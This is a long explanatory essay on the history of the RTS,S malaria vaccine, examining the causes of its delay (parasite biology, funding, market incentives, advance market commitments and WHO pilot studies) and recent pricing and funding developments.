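# Why the malaria vaccine came so late, and what the case says about the cost of slowing technology

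## What does the essay say delayed the malaria vaccine?

A single-celled parasite, *Plasmodium*, causes malaria, and female *Anopheles* mosquitoes spread it from person to person. *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025), the World Health Organization's (WHO) summary of its latest annual malaria report, estimates that the disease killed 610,000 people in 2024, out of 282 million cases. About 95 percent of the deaths were in the WHO's African region, mostly among children under five. Charles Laveran, a French doctor at a military hospital in Algiers, first saw the parasite in 1880. The WHO recommended a malaria vaccine for broad use 141 years later, in October 2021. The drug company GSK developed the vaccine, RTS,S, with the US Army's Walter Reed research institute and other partners.

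*Why we didn't get a malaria vaccine sooner* (2023), a Works in Progress essay by Saloni Dattani, Rachel Glennerster and Siddhartha Haria, attributes the delay mainly to a lack of financial incentive and urgency, especially in recent decades, though it grants that the parasite is an unusually hard target. Dattani's forum post announcing the essay, also titled *Why we didn't get a malaria vaccine sooner* (2023), has a slightly different emphasis. It calls the parasite's complexity a fundamental reason and money the recurring obstacle. Dattani is a global health researcher at Our World in Data and a founding editor of the magazine, Haria leads policy at the Development Innovation Lab, and Glennerster is an economist at the University of Chicago. Glennerster had proposed a way of paying for this kind of vaccine in a 2004 book with Michael Kremer, so the essay was written with a remedy already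 in mind.

### Why the parasite is a hard target

A feeding mosquito injects perhaps 50 to 100 malaria parasites into the skin, in a form called sporozoites. *Characterization of T-cell immune responses in clinical trials* estimates that about a third of them travel through the blood to the liver over a couple of hours. The fastest arrive in 10 to 15 minutes, according to the malaria immunologist Fidel Zavala (2022, in *RTS,S*), who is also the source for much of the immunology below. Inside a liver cell, the sporozoite changes form and multiplies. One to two weeks later, tens of thousands of its offspring break out and enter red blood cells. There each one makes 8 to 24 more and bursts the cell (Palatnik-de-Sousa and Nico, 2020, in *The Delay in the Licensing of Protozoal Vaccines*). In *Plasmodium falciparum*, the species RTS,S targets, the cells burst every 48 hours, causing the fevers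 and chills. Some parasites turn into sexual forms, which the next mosquito picks up.

So a vaccine aimed at sporozoites has very little time to work, and it has to be nearly perfect, because one survivor in the liver is enough to cause the disease. Viruses are easier to vaccinate against because infected cells keep releasing new virus particles of the same kind, which gives antibodies repeated chances to stop them, and the infection itself boosts the antibody response. Antibodies against sporozoites are useless once the parasite is inside a liver cell, and boosting them later doesn't help because the parasite stops making the protein they recognise. Zavala gives this difference as the reason COVID-19 vaccines came so much faster and protect so much better.

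Vaccine designers also have little natural immunity to copy. A person can catch malaria dozens of times without becoming fully immune, an immunologist explains in *Outsmarting Malaria*, published by the American Association of Immunologists. Repeated infections make the illness milder but rarely prevent another infection.

Practical problems also delayed the vaccine. Most vaccines now in use contain only a few of a germ's proteins. *Plasmodium* has over 5,000 genes and shows different surface proteins at different stages, so researchers had to work out which to use. To test a candidate, they want an animal that catches something close to human malaria from a mosquito, but each *Plasmodium* species is closely adapted to its own hosts. In the 1930s and 1940s, scientists screened drugs on infected birds, and several of those drugs turned out to have serious side effects in people. The parasite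 is also hard to grow in a laboratory because it needs a different host and different conditions for each part of its life. Irving's *In Vitro Malaria Sporozoite Production May Lead to Cheaper Vaccines* reports that researchers have since found a way to culture sporozoites without mosquitoes. Nobody had that method while RTS,S was in development.

The Works in Progress essay slightly overstates the case when it adds that no other vaccine exists for a parasite that causes disease in humans. Palatnik-de-Sousa and Nico list a live vaccine against leishmaniasis, another parasitic disease, that is licensed in Uzbekistan. RTS,S was still the first vaccine against a human parasite to enter routine immunisation.

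### From 1880 to the end of the eradication campaign

Laveran found the parasite in the blood of 26 of 44 malaria patients, and in no one without the disease. Robert Koch, one of the most eminent scientists of the time, dismissed the finding, but others replicated it. In 1897 Ronald Ross showed that mosquitoes transmit the parasite. After that, most of the effort went into killing mosquitoes.

A few people did try to make vaccines in this period, though the essay leaves them out. According to *Vaccination With Sporozoites*, the Sergent brothers gave canaries heat-killed sporozoites more than a century ago and got partial protection. In 1946 Jules Freund mixed killed bird and monkey parasites with an adjuvant, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response. The mixture looked promising in animals, but the adjuvant was too toxic for people. Michael Heidelberger's group injected volunteers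 with killed parasites and protected none of them. These failures are evidence that biology was the early obstacle, since injecting killed germs had worked for other diseases.

From the 1920s to the 1940s, doctors deliberately gave malaria to patients with advanced syphilis because the high fever killed the syphilis bacteria. Researchers could study malaria in these patients until penicillin ended the practice.

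Ignace Vincke and Marcel Lips found the first rodent malaria parasite, *Plasmodium berghei*, in a thicket rat in the Belgian Congo in 1948, after two years of catching and testing hundreds of wild rats. They passed the infection to laboratory rodents and sent the parasite to colleagues abroad, along with the mosquito that carries it. The mosquito bred badly in captivity, and for 16 years laboratories elsewhere could not get the parasite to complete its life cycle.

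The solution was in the original papers, where Vincke and Lips had written that the rats caught malaria in forests at 18 to 21°C. Researchers abroad had been working at around 30°C. Heat kills the early stages of this parasite in the mosquito, and four hours at 28°C after the infecting meal is enough to stop sporozoites from forming. Meir Yoeli and Jerome Vanderberg noticed the forest temperatures, cooled their mosquitoes, and reported the full cycle in 1964.

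By then most of the field was working to eradicate malaria with existing tools. The insecticide DDT, which Paul Müller and colleagues discovered in 1939, had helped to clear malaria from Sardinia within four years, and in 1955 the WHO launched a programme to eradicate the disease worldwide. Its planners assumed that their tools were good enough and that success depended on execution. Field scientists became operators and managers who followed standard manuals. The WHO limited its research funding, and American funding also shrank once the United States was free of malaria. Meanwhile, mosquitoes were evolving resistance to DDT, which researchers had seen in *Anopheles* by 1951, and the programme left out sub-Saharan Africa almost entirely. The United States, which had supplied more than 85 percent of the WHO's special malaria fund, stopped contributing in 1963. In 1969 the World Health Assembly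 gave up on eradicating malaria in the near future. By then the US Army had returned to malaria research because troops in Vietnam were being infected with drug-resistant parasites.

### From irradiated mosquitoes to RTS,S

With a usable rodent model, results came quickly. In 1967 Ruth Nussenzweig, Vanderberg and colleagues weakened sporozoites with X-rays, so that the parasites could provoke an immune response but not multiply, and injected them into mice. When the team later exposed the mice to infection, 37 percent of the vaccinated animals developed malaria, against 90 percent of the unvaccinated. (The essay places this team at the National Institutes of Health and Walter Reed; Zavala credits Nussenzweig's laboratory at New York University.)

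This was hard to turn into a product because the sporozoites came from ground-up mosquito glands full of microbes and insect debris. They also had to go straight into a vein. *Intradermal immunization of mice with radiation-attenuated sporozoites of Plasmodium yoelii* cites an experiment in which intravenous doses protected 95 percent of mice and other routes only 24 to 32 percent. Researchers could not inject that mixture into a person's bloodstream, so they irradiated whole mosquitoes and let them bite volunteers. In 1973, repeated exposures over seven months fully protected one of three volunteers. *Five decades of clinical assessment of whole-sporozoite malaria vaccines* (Nunes-Cabaço, Moita and Prudêncio, 2022) reports that only a few clinical studies of the approach followed in the rest of the century.

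In the mouse work, though, blood serum from protected mice had formed a visible clump around sporozoites, so something on the parasite's surface was attracting antibodies. Researchers identified it in 1980 as the circumsporozoite protein, and US government scientists sequenced its gene in 1984. These dates come from Gavi's *It Took 35 years to Get a Malaria Vaccine. Why?*, Pratik Pawar's investigation for the magazine Undark, which Dattani and her co-authors draw on. The army then wanted a vaccine for its troops and brought in Smith, Kline & French, a forerunner of GSK. The first candidate tested in people, in 1986, was safe but protected only one volunteer in six.

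RTS,S followed in 1987, according to *Mosquirix™ RTS, S/AS01 Vaccine Development, Immunogenicity, and Efficacy*. Its design borrows from a vaccine against a different disease, hepatitis B, and the name lists the parts:

- **R** is the repeat region of the circumsporozoite protein, where four building blocks (asparagine, alanine, asparagine, proline) recur dozens of times. Antibodies that bind here immobilise the sporozoite before it can enter a liver cell.
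- **T** is a stretch of the same protein containing T-cell epitopes, short segments that the immune system's T cells recognise.
- **S** is the surface protein of the hepatitis B virus, fused to R and T to make one long molecule.
- The second **S**, after the comma, is more of the same hepatitis B protein, left unfused.

The vaccine includes extra S because hepatitis B surface protein made in yeast assembles itself into virus-like particles, which provoke a strong immune response. *Malaria Vaccine Development and How External Forces Shape It* explains that the makers combine one part RTS with four parts plain S to preserve this self-assembly. The essay calls the hepatitis protein an adjuvant, which confuses it with the separate adjuvant that GSK adds. An early version of that adjuvant contained lipids and an extract of Chilean soapbark.

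Choosing among such mixtures was slow. No blood test could reliably show who was protected, so researchers needed challenge trials, in which vaccinated volunteers let infected mosquitoes bite them and take drugs if they fall ill. These trials became convenient to run only when researchers could feed mosquitoes on laboratory-grown parasites instead of on infected people. *The Ability to Inoculate Purified Malaria Sporozoites* (Good, 2014) dates the first infection of volunteers by such mosquitoes to 1986. More than a dozen vaccines based on the circumsporozoite protein failed before RTS,S protected six of seven volunteers in a trial at Walter Reed, run in 1996 and published in 1997.

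A trial of seven people was too small to give a precise estimate. Six successes out of seven are consistent with a true protection rate anywhere from about 42 percent to over 99 percent, and a field trial in Gambian men the next year found only 34 percent fewer infections. But this was the first formulation good enough to take through the usual sequence of human trials. Phase 1 trials are small studies of safety, phase 2 trials are larger and look for the right dose and early signs of benefit, and phase 3 trials test in thousands of people whether the vaccine works. Because the vaccine was for small children, the developers tested it first in adults, then in older children, and finally in infants. The phase 3 trial, from 2009 to 2014, enrolled more than 15,000 children in seven African countries.

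### Four causes and 141 years

The Works in Progress essay concludes that development "stalled over and over again" for four reasons. The eradication campaign drew attention and research away. Funding and urgency were lacking once malaria had become a distant problem for the West. Clinical trials were complex, long and expensive. Regulatory demands rose and shifted, above all when the WHO asked in 2015 for pilot studies before wider use. The essay does not list the parasite itself as a cause, although much of its narrative is about it.

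Other writers weigh the causes of the delay differently. Palatnik-de-Sousa and Nico also blame neglect of the poor and low profits, but they begin with how late scientists worked out the parasites' life cycles and with the long co-evolution of parasites and their hosts. Ashley Birkett, who ran the malaria vaccine programme at the non-profit PATH, told Pawar that malaria is probably ten times harder than COVID-19 as a vaccine target. Birkett added that drugs and other tools were already controlling the disease, which made a vaccine less urgent, but also thought the lack of urgency was partly because the victims were poor African children.

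One way to compare these explanations is to ask, for each period, which obstacle's removal would have brought the vaccine sooner. The essay does not divide the years this way, but its dates and those in Pawar's article allow a rough attempt.

| Period | Years | Main obstacle | Could different choices have shortened it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1880–1948 | 68 | No rodent model; crude vaccine methods | Hardly |
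| 1948–1964 | 16 | Mosquitoes too warm; from 1955, researchers busy with eradication | Yes, by a good deal |
| 1964–1984 | 20 | Finding the right protein | Somewhat |
| 1984–1997 | 13 | Making a formulation that protects | Partly, with more teams at work |
| 1997–2009 | 12 | Phase 1 and 2 trials, short of money | Yes |
| 2009–2015 | 6 | Phase 3 trial and review | A little |
| 2015–2021 | 6 | Pilot studies | Disputed |

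The first of the four causes began in 1955, after more than half of the 141 years had passed. It is hard to see what a government or company could have done in those earlier years to speed up the vaccine. With more money, researchers might have found a rodent parasite sooner, but nobody in 1900 could have cloned a gene.

The 16 years after 1948 are different because the missing fact was already in print. Dattani and her co-authors in Works in Progress think the step could have come earlier through a closer reading of Vincke and Lips, more people working on the problem, or luck. Vanderberg later remarked that another African species, *Plasmodium yoelii*, tolerates a wider range of temperatures and would have saved many years if someone had found it first. Finding an easier species may not have required much luck. When Irène Landau later discovered several more rodent parasites, they proved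 less rare than researchers had supposed, so a wider search might well have found one. The eradication campaign probably made the problem worse by reducing the number of researchers, but the problem was already seven years old when the campaign began.

Finding the right temperature in 1950 would probably not have brought the vaccine 14 years earlier. The X-ray experiment came three years after the temperature fix and used no technology that was new in the 1960s, so it could have happened in the 1950s. The later steps would have been harder to bring forward. Nussenzweig's team needed monoclonal antibodies, a technique of the 1970s, to identify the circumsporozoite protein, and RTS,S depends on the genetic engineering that produced the hepatitis B vaccine in the 1980s. An earlier start would have given researchers more years to work with whole sporozoites, and perhaps a different vaccine, but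 not RTS,S much before 1987.

The technology was available from 1987, so choices about money and rules could matter most in the 34 years that followed. The first nine or so went largely on failed formulations, and nobody knows how much time more money would have saved. For the later years, the essay compares RTS,S with the average successful vaccine, which takes nine years to get through trials and approval. RTS,S took 23, from 1998 to 2021. The difference is 14 years, about a tenth of the 141. That is closer to an upper limit on the avoidable delay than an estimate of it, because a partly effective vaccine for infants, with no blood test to show who is protected, would have needed longer than average even with the most generous funding.

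## How much did weak funding and a poor market hold the vaccine back?

The 1998 trial in the Gambia, which found 34 percent fewer infections, enrolled 300 men according to the Works in Progress essay, or 250 according to Pawar's article on Gavi's website. It followed them for four months, and the vaccine's protection seemed to fade over that time. Brian Greenwood, an infectious disease specialist who helped run the trial, told Pawar that the people involved were mostly academics interested in the immunology, and that nobody was pushing for a public health tool.

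The US Army lost interest at this point because its officials doubted that the vaccine would protect troops well enough. Partial protection could still be very valuable to a child who catches malaria several times a year. In 1999 Ripley Ballou, an army vaccine researcher at Walter Reed, flew to Belgium with colleagues to ask GSK's executives to back trials in children. They agreed on condition that someone else share the cost. The project would probably fail, and GSK committed to selling any vaccine without profit. Ballou's team found a partner in the Malaria Vaccine Initiative, which PATH had set up only a year earlier with a grant from the Gates Foundation. If that grant had come five years later, RTS,S might well have been delayed by five years too.

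The next trials enrolled children aged 6 to 11, then 1 to 4, then infants. No blood test could show whether the vaccine had protected someone, so the researchers also had to repeat the work in several places and at several doses. At some sites they had to turn a bare concrete shell into a laboratory. Birkett described the routine to Pawar as "generate the data, go and raise the money, design the protocol", over and over. A company that expected large sales would have been planning and paying for the next trial while the current one was still running.

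In the final phase 2 trial, the vaccine cut infections in infants by 66 percent over three months, though the true figure could have been between 43 and 80 percent. By then there were new donors, including the Global Fund in 2002 and the US President's Malaria Initiative in 2005, and funders paid for phase 3. So the shortage of money held the vaccine back mostly between 1999 and 2009.

By 2015 RTS,S had spent 17 years in trials, compared with an average of eight for a vaccine, and had cost more than $550 million. Recent trials of rotavirus vaccines, which prevent a severe diarrhoeal disease, cost $100 million to $200 million. A lack of money cannot explain all nine extra years, because any sponsor would have had to test the vaccine in successively younger age groups, which took about ten years by Greenwood's estimate. Neither Pawar nor Dattani and her co-authors count the time researchers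 lost raising funds. Three to five years seems a reasonable guess for the delay caused by weak funding. That guess leaves out rival vaccines that nobody started for lack of money, and those could have mattered more.

### Why so few companies tried

Drug companies normally recover the cost of research by charging high prices in rich countries while a patent lasts, but a malaria vaccine has almost no customers there. In sub-Saharan Africa, health spending is about $73 per person per year, roughly an eightieth of the figure in wealthy countries, and the people most at risk are poorer than the region's average. Charging a high price there would shut out most of the children who need the vaccine. And since 94 percent of vaccine projects fail, a company also has to cover the cost of many failures with the revenue from each success.

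Aid agencies can buy on behalf of the poor, but this creates what economists call the hold-up problem. Suppose a firm spends $500 million on trials and a factory, after which each dose costs $3 to make. If it expects to sell 100 million doses, it needs $8 a dose to break even. But once the firm has spent the money, a dominant buyer can offer only $4. The firm will lose $400 million if it accepts and $500 million if it refuses, so it accepts. A firm that expects such an offer won't invest in the trials or the factory.

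This can happen even when the buyer isn't greedy. Gavi, the alliance that pays for vaccines in low-income countries, supplies 90 percent of Africa's vaccines by the essay's figure, and money it saves on price can vaccinate more children. The hold-up problem helps explain why so few other companies joined in developing what Ballou called "a vaccine that nobody wants to pay for". It fits GSK's own position less well, because GSK had given up its profit in advance.

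To compare research spending with the harm malaria does, Dattani and her co-authors use the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is one year of healthy life lost to death or illness. Malaria causes about 46.4 million DALYs a year. If preventing one is worth $100, preventing all of them is worth about $4.6 billion a year. The $100 figure is very low, since Britain's health service will pay about £30,000 for the same gain. Yet donors and industry together have spent only about $160 million a year on malaria vaccine research since 2007, or one twenty-ninth of the $4.6 billion.

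This comparison overstates a vaccine's value a little, because no malaria vaccine prevents all malaria. A vaccine that removed a third of the burden would be worth about $1.5 billion every year at the same price, before subtracting the cost of making and delivering it. That is still nearly ten times the research budget, so the world was almost certainly spending too little. But we can't tell from this how much sooner a bigger budget would have produced a vaccine, because that depends on how many of the delays money could have removed.

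### Paying for a vaccine before it exists

Most of the money for malaria vaccines has been push funding, meaning grants that pay for research before anyone knows the result. Grants suit basic science and projects where the funder knows who is best placed to do the work. But the funder pays even if the project fails, and has to choose between researchers who all have reason to oversell their prospects. A prize pays only for success, but it works best for inventions that anyone can copy. Vaccines are hard to copy because so much of the manufacturing know-how is never written down, so a prize could lead to a vaccine without a factory large enough to make it.

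Under an advance market commitment, donors sign a binding promise to subsidise a vaccine that does not yet exist. They set the standard it must meet and the amount they will add to the price of each early dose. They pay only if a firm develops such a vaccine and countries want it enough to pay a small share themselves. In return for the subsidy, the firm must keep its price close to the cost of production. The commitment deals with hold-up because the donors fix the price before the firm invests and can't force it down afterwards.

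Kremer and Glennerster proposed such a commitment for malaria in their 2004 book, *Strong Medicine*. Donors would have promised about $3.2 billion and paid $13 to $15 a person for the first 200 million people immunised. The expected cost was under $15 per DALY. Nobody took up the proposal. In the essay, Glennerster and her co-authors call this a missed opportunity and think a commitment would probably have sped up the vaccine.

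Later prices give some reason to doubt that $15 a child would have been enough. The Center for Global Development's *Malaria Vaccines*, written as the vaccines entered routine use in 2024, lists RTS,S at $9.81 a dose, or about $39 for the four doses a child needs. Adjusted for two decades of inflation, $15 would have covered only about two-thirds of that. GSK would have lost money on every child unless it had found a cheaper way to make the vaccine. It might have done so, since a guaranteed order for 200 million people would have been a good reason to build a bigger plant. R21, the second vaccine, cost $3.90 a dose, which is close to what Kremer and Glennerster had in mind.

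The low odds of success would also have discouraged new firms. For a firm starting from nothing, with a 6 percent chance of success, a $3.2 billion market has an expected value of about $190 million, before the cost of making the doses. Most failed projects end early, before much money is spent, so some firms might still have tried. RTS,S was already in phase 2 trials by 2004, so the promise would mainly have shortened the waits between its trials.

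### The pneumococcal test

Donors tried the idea once on a large scale, for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. It was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007 and opened the scheme in 2009. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) review its results in *Advance Market Commitments*. All three belonged to the expert group that helped design the scheme.

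The designers tied the money to capacity because, if donors simply add a subsidy to each dose, a lone supplier can build a small factory and still collect the whole fund, only more slowly. Poor countries would need an estimated 200 million doses a year. A firm that promised to supply a given share of those doses for ten years, at no more than $3.50 each, secured the same share of the $1.5 billion. GSK and Pfizer each began by promising 30 million doses a year, which secured each of them 15 percent, or $225 million.

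A third supplier, the Serum Institute of India, later qualified. By 2016 the scheme was distributing enough vaccine for more than 50 million children a year, and Kremer and colleagues credit the vaccines with saving 700,000 lives.

That number includes lives the vaccines would have saved without the commitment. Kremer and colleagues admit that they "lack a valid counterfactual", since nobody knows when the vaccines would otherwise have arrived or at what price. Their best substitute is rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without a commitment. Pneumococcal vaccine coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the global average almost five years faster than rotavirus vaccine coverage did, and shortages were milder. They calculate that if pneumococcal vaccine had spread as slowly as rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer infants would have received it and more than 12 million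 additional DALYs would have been lost.

Taken at face value, that is about $125 of the donors' fund per DALY, which is cheap. But that figure rests on comparing two vaccines that differed in more than their funding. Kremer and colleagues answer that the vaccine was such good value (about $83 per DALY at the early prices) that the commitment was worth making even if it had only a small chance of speeding things up. This is a fair argument for trying such a scheme again, though it is weak evidence that the first one worked.

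Activists objected that the donors had overpaid, because $3.50 was more than a dose cost to make. Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one firm would probably have accepted less, since both stayed in the program when the price fell to $2.90. But they argue that offering too little is the worse mistake. They estimate that $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if the lower price carried even a 4 percent risk that the firms would drop out.

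For malaria, the more serious objection is that the pneumococcal vaccines already existed in some form. Children in rich countries were getting one, and versions for the strains common in poor countries were in late trials before the donors pledged anything. The scheme therefore tested whether a promise of money can get factories built, and it provides almost no evidence on whether such a promise can get someone to invent a vaccine that does not yet exist.

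Kremer and colleagues draw the same distinction and think a commitment for a distant target might do more good. They say an easy target was chosen for political reasons. Companies with a nearly finished product lobby for it, and few politicians will spend effort on a success that may come after they leave office. The pneumococcal contract would also be a poor template for malaria. In *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022) built a formal model of the bargaining and found that the best terms differ markedly depending on how far along the product is.

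### The copycat problem

A successful first vaccine shows other developers that a vaccine is possible. R21 targets the same parasite protein as RTS,S, and its makers could learn from two decades of GSK's trials. A company has less reason to go first if a later, cheaper vaccine can take most of the sales and subsidy.

Donors could pay only the first firm to finish, but a rival that finished a day later would get nothing, and patients might get the worse vaccine. Dattani and her co-authors suggest rewarding the best vaccine developed within a fixed window, perhaps six months. In *Strong Medicine*, Kremer and Glennerster preferred to concentrate the money on one supplier and rely on the price cap. The designers of the pneumococcal scheme held money back for later entrants because they wanted competition and a steady supply. Kremer and colleagues warn that when a vaccine is still far off, splitting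 the fund weakens the incentive to be first and may make the scheme much more expensive.

The choice is difficult for malaria. The WHO recommended RTS,S in 2021 and R21 in 2023, so a six-month window would have excluded R21. In 2024 the Serum Institute could make about 100 million doses of R21 a year, while GSK could make 8 million of RTS,S. R21 also cost well under half as much per dose. Protecting the pioneer would have directed the subsidy to the scarcer, more expensive vaccine. But R21 was developed without any commitment, so perhaps the follower needs less help.

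### Money after approval

Approval didn't end the shortage. Nigeria has about a third of the world's malaria deaths, and its government spends about $10 per person per year on health. Four doses of R21 cost more than $15 in 2024, and Nigeria's average income was just high enough to disqualify it from most of Gavi's help.

Prices have since come down. In November 2025 Gavi and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, agreed a deal that would cut the price of R21 to $2.99 a dose within a year, according to UN News' *Malaria vaccine price cut set to protect 7 million more children* (2025). In October 2026 they announced a deal to cut the price of RTS,S by about 40 percent, to €5.50, by early 2027. allAfrica's *Gavi and Unicef Secure Lower Malaria Vaccine Price* (2026) reports that an international vaccine fund makes an advance payment, production moves to Bharat Biotech in India, and UNICEF starts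 buying at the new price only after the WHO has approved a new factory.

UNICEF's supply director, Leila Pakkala, called the deal a strong signal in support of innovation. The deal is good news for children now, but it may discourage companies from developing a better malaria vaccine, since they would have to compete with a product that sells for $3.

By October 2026 UNICEF had delivered more than 74 million doses, and 25 African countries were giving the vaccines routinely. But Gavi has less money for them than it planned. The United States withdrew $1.58 billion of support in 2025, and Gavi's chief executive, Sania Nishtar, said the malaria programme took the heaviest cuts, as Arab News' *Children’s lives at risk from US funding cuts to vaccine alliance* reports. Gavi lowered its goal from 85 percent of eligible children to 70 percent. Its board papers estimate 19,000 additional deaths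 from the malaria cuts, according to a Reuters story carried by GDN Online.

Some of the money may come back. According to Pakistan Today's *Gavi eyes restored US funding for malaria vaccines* (2026), the US government promised in June 2026 to release $600 million that Congress had approved but the health secretary had withheld, and Gavi expected malaria to be a priority for the money. The article gives no payment date. A grant of up to $214 million from the charity evaluator GiveWell would restore the 85 percent goal if Gavi's board approves it in December, according to allAfrica's *Gavi Seeks Sh28bn Grant to Expand Malaria Vaccination in Africa* (2026).

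Even Gavi's original plan was small compared with the need. It aimed to vaccinate 52 million children by 2030 and prevent 180,000 deaths, for about $1.4 billion. The Center for Global Development estimated in 2024 that about 2.5 million unvaccinated children would die of malaria over the same years, and that vaccines could save roughly 800,000 of them. The extra doses would cost $1.1 billion for infants alone, or $1.7 billion including older children, and delivery could cost about as much again. At those costs, R21 would save a life for about $4,200, which compares well with the best programmes in global health.

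The 800,000 figure is best treated as an upper limit. It assumes that countries could reach nearly every child almost at once, and it takes the one-third reduction in deaths from a model of children who complete the course. Many children miss the fourth dose, which is due around their second birthday, long after the third. ABC News' *The new malaria vaccine helps in Africa but faces dosing test* (2026) reports that only 46 percent of eligible children got it in the pilot areas and 25 percent in Cameroon. Parents in Cameroon and the pilot countries mostly wanted the vaccine, but they missed the last dose because the clinic was expensive to reach, because they had work or other children to look after, or because nobody reminded them.

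## Was the WHO right to ask for pilot studies before wider use?

The phase 3 trial of RTS,S enrolled 8,922 children aged 5 to 17 months and 6,537 infants aged 6 to 12 weeks. One group got four doses of the vaccine, another got three doses and then a different vaccine, and a control group got only other vaccines. Over about four years, four doses prevented 36 percent of malaria episodes and 32 percent of severe cases in the older children, according to *Safety profile of the RTS,S/AS01 malaria vaccine in infants and children* (Guerra Mendoza, Garric and colleagues, 2019), whose lead authors work for GSK. The infants got less protection.

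These figures are low for a childhood vaccine, but malaria is so common in the trial areas that the vaccine still prevents a lot of illness. *Feasibility, safety, and impact of the RTS,S/AS01E malaria vaccine* (Asante, Mathanga and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,774 fewer cases for every 1,000 children who had four doses.

The European Medicines Agency reviewed the vaccine under a procedure for products made in Europe for use elsewhere, and in July 2015 it concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks. The WHO's advisers met that autumn, and in January 2016 the WHO recommended pilot studies in the older age group before any wider use.

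### Why the WHO hesitated

WHO's *Full evidence report on the RTS,S/AS01 malaria vaccine* (2021) gives three reasons for the pilot studies. The first was that nobody knew whether ordinary clinics could get enough children back for the fourth dose. Without that dose, the vaccine prevented only 1 percent of severe malaria over the whole trial, according to *Progress with viral vectored malaria vaccines*. Three doses cut severe cases early on, but more followed later, probably because protected children had built up less natural immunity.

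The second reason was that nobody had shown the vaccine saved lives. Children in the trial had bed nets and good medical care, so few died of malaria, and the trial was too small to measure an effect on deaths.

The third was safety. The trial had found three safety signals, meaning harms that were more common among vaccinated children, either because of the vaccine or by chance.

| | Four doses | Three doses | Controls |
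|---|---|---|---|
| Meningitis cases, ages 5–17 months | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Cerebral malaria cases, ages 5–17 months | 19 | 24 | 10 |
| Deaths among girls, all ages | 2.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| Deaths among boys, all ages | 1.9% | 1.7% | 2.2% |

The three groups were about equal in size. If the vaccine had no effect on meningitis, each of the 22 cases had a one-in-three chance of being in the control group, and the chance of seeing one or none there was about 1 in 600. But a large trial tracks many possible harms, and some will look alarming by luck. The cases had different causes and no consistent timing, and some came more than 1,000 days after the first dose. Vaccinated infants showed no excess, with 12 cases in the two vaccine groups and 6 among half as many controls. The single case among the older controls was the unusual figure, since they had far less meningitis than the unvaccinated infants.

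The deaths among girls are harder to dismiss because the excess appeared in both age groups. In *RTS,S Malaria Vaccine and Increased Mortality in Girls*, Klein, Shann and colleagues (2016) calculated that if the vaccine were harmless, a gap this large would appear by chance only 6 times in 10,000. They also had a precedent, because health authorities had withdrawn a high-dose measles vaccine that doubled deaths among girls but not boys in the 1980s. The WHO attributed the gap to unusually few deaths among girls in the control group. The table fits that explanation, since vaccinated girls died at nearly the same rate as unvaccinated boys. Klein and colleagues replied that vaccinated girls still died more often than vaccinated boys. They accepted that the WHO might be right, but wanted an answer before the vaccine entered routine use.

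The Works in Progress essay makes the WHO's worries sound weaker than they were. It describes the evidence as "speculative" post-hoc analysis, meaning researchers looked for a pattern after seeing the data. That is true of the girls' deaths, but the meningitis excess came from the trial's main safety analysis. The essay also leaves out cerebral malaria and places all the meningitis cases at two trial sites, when the WHO's figure is 64 percent.

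Low efficacy mattered too. Katharine Collins, a co-inventor of R21, told Dattani and Trefethen on the podcast *Hard Drugs* that the WHO faced a "tough call", weighing the safety signals against a benefit that many in the field thought too small. Some researchers thought even the eventual approval was too lenient. In *Leaky Vaccines* (2024), the anthropologists Graham and Peeters Grietens ask why the WHO settled for 39 percent efficacy after setting a goal of 80 percent. Collins says modelling changed people's minds by showing how much good a weak vaccine can do against a very common disease.

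### What the pilots found

The pilot programme covered 158 areas of Ghana, Kenya and Malawi, each with about 4,000 births a year. Half the areas, chosen at random, introduced the vaccine in 2019, and the rest waited. Staff at 18 hospitals got equipment and training to diagnose meningitis and cerebral malaria properly, and a network of 26,000 local people reported children's deaths.

By April 2021, about 653,000 children had received at least one dose. Asante and colleagues compared the two sets of areas using rate ratios, where 1 means no difference. The ratio was 0.63 for meningitis and 1.03 for cerebral malaria. The vaccine's effect on deaths was about the same in girls and boys, with a ratio of 1.03. Hospital admissions for severe malaria fell by 32 percent.

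The meningitis estimate is imprecise, and the true ratio could be as high as 1.79. About three-quarters of children in the vaccine areas had been vaccinated, so a tenfold risk like the one in the trial would have raised the ratio to nearly 8. The pilots therefore ruled out an increase as large as the trial's but could have missed a doubling of the risk. For girls' deaths, the trial's pattern should have produced a ratio of about 1.9, but the highest plausible value was 1.21.

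*WHO's rollout of malaria vaccine in Africa* (Aaby, Fisker and colleagues, 2020) argued for four to five years of follow-up before any decision. After the WHO recommended the vaccine after two years, *RTS,S/AS01 malaria vaccine* (2023), a critique in The Lancet Infectious Diseases, objected that the data still did not rule out extra deaths among girls and, correctly at the time, that the effect on overall deaths was not statistically significant.

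The final results, which The Lancet published in May 2026, settled it. In the vaccine areas, 5,576 children old enough to have had three doses died of causes other than injury, against 6,152 in the comparison areas. That is 9 percent fewer, but the areas may have differed in population or in how dangerous they were for children. To correct for this, the researchers also counted deaths among children whose age made them ineligible for the vaccine:

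- **Vaccine areas:** 5,576 eligible ÷ 7,534 ineligible = 0.74
- **Comparison areas:** 6,152 eligible ÷ 7,044 ineligible = 0.87
- **Double ratio:** 0.74 ÷ 0.87 = 0.85

More ineligible children died in the vaccine areas, so those areas probably already had more children or higher risks, and the simple comparison had understated the benefit. The published ratio is 0.87 rather than 0.85 because the researchers calculated it for each country and then combined the three. The true value probably lies between 0.77 and 0.97. *Expert comment*, from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, whose researchers worked on the study, describes the 0.87 ratio as one in eight deaths averted. It says the team counted deaths from all causes because many children die at home without a diagnosis.

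Most children missed the fourth dose, but by 2021 this no longer prevented approval. Phase 3 children who had three doses had shown no excess of severe malaria over seven years, and in 2019 the WHO's advisers agreed that a recommendation need not depend on fourth-dose coverage. The WHO also recommended the vaccine without proof that it reduced deaths, accepting the fall in severe malaria as a good enough sign that it would. So of the three original reasons for the pilots, only safety required them.

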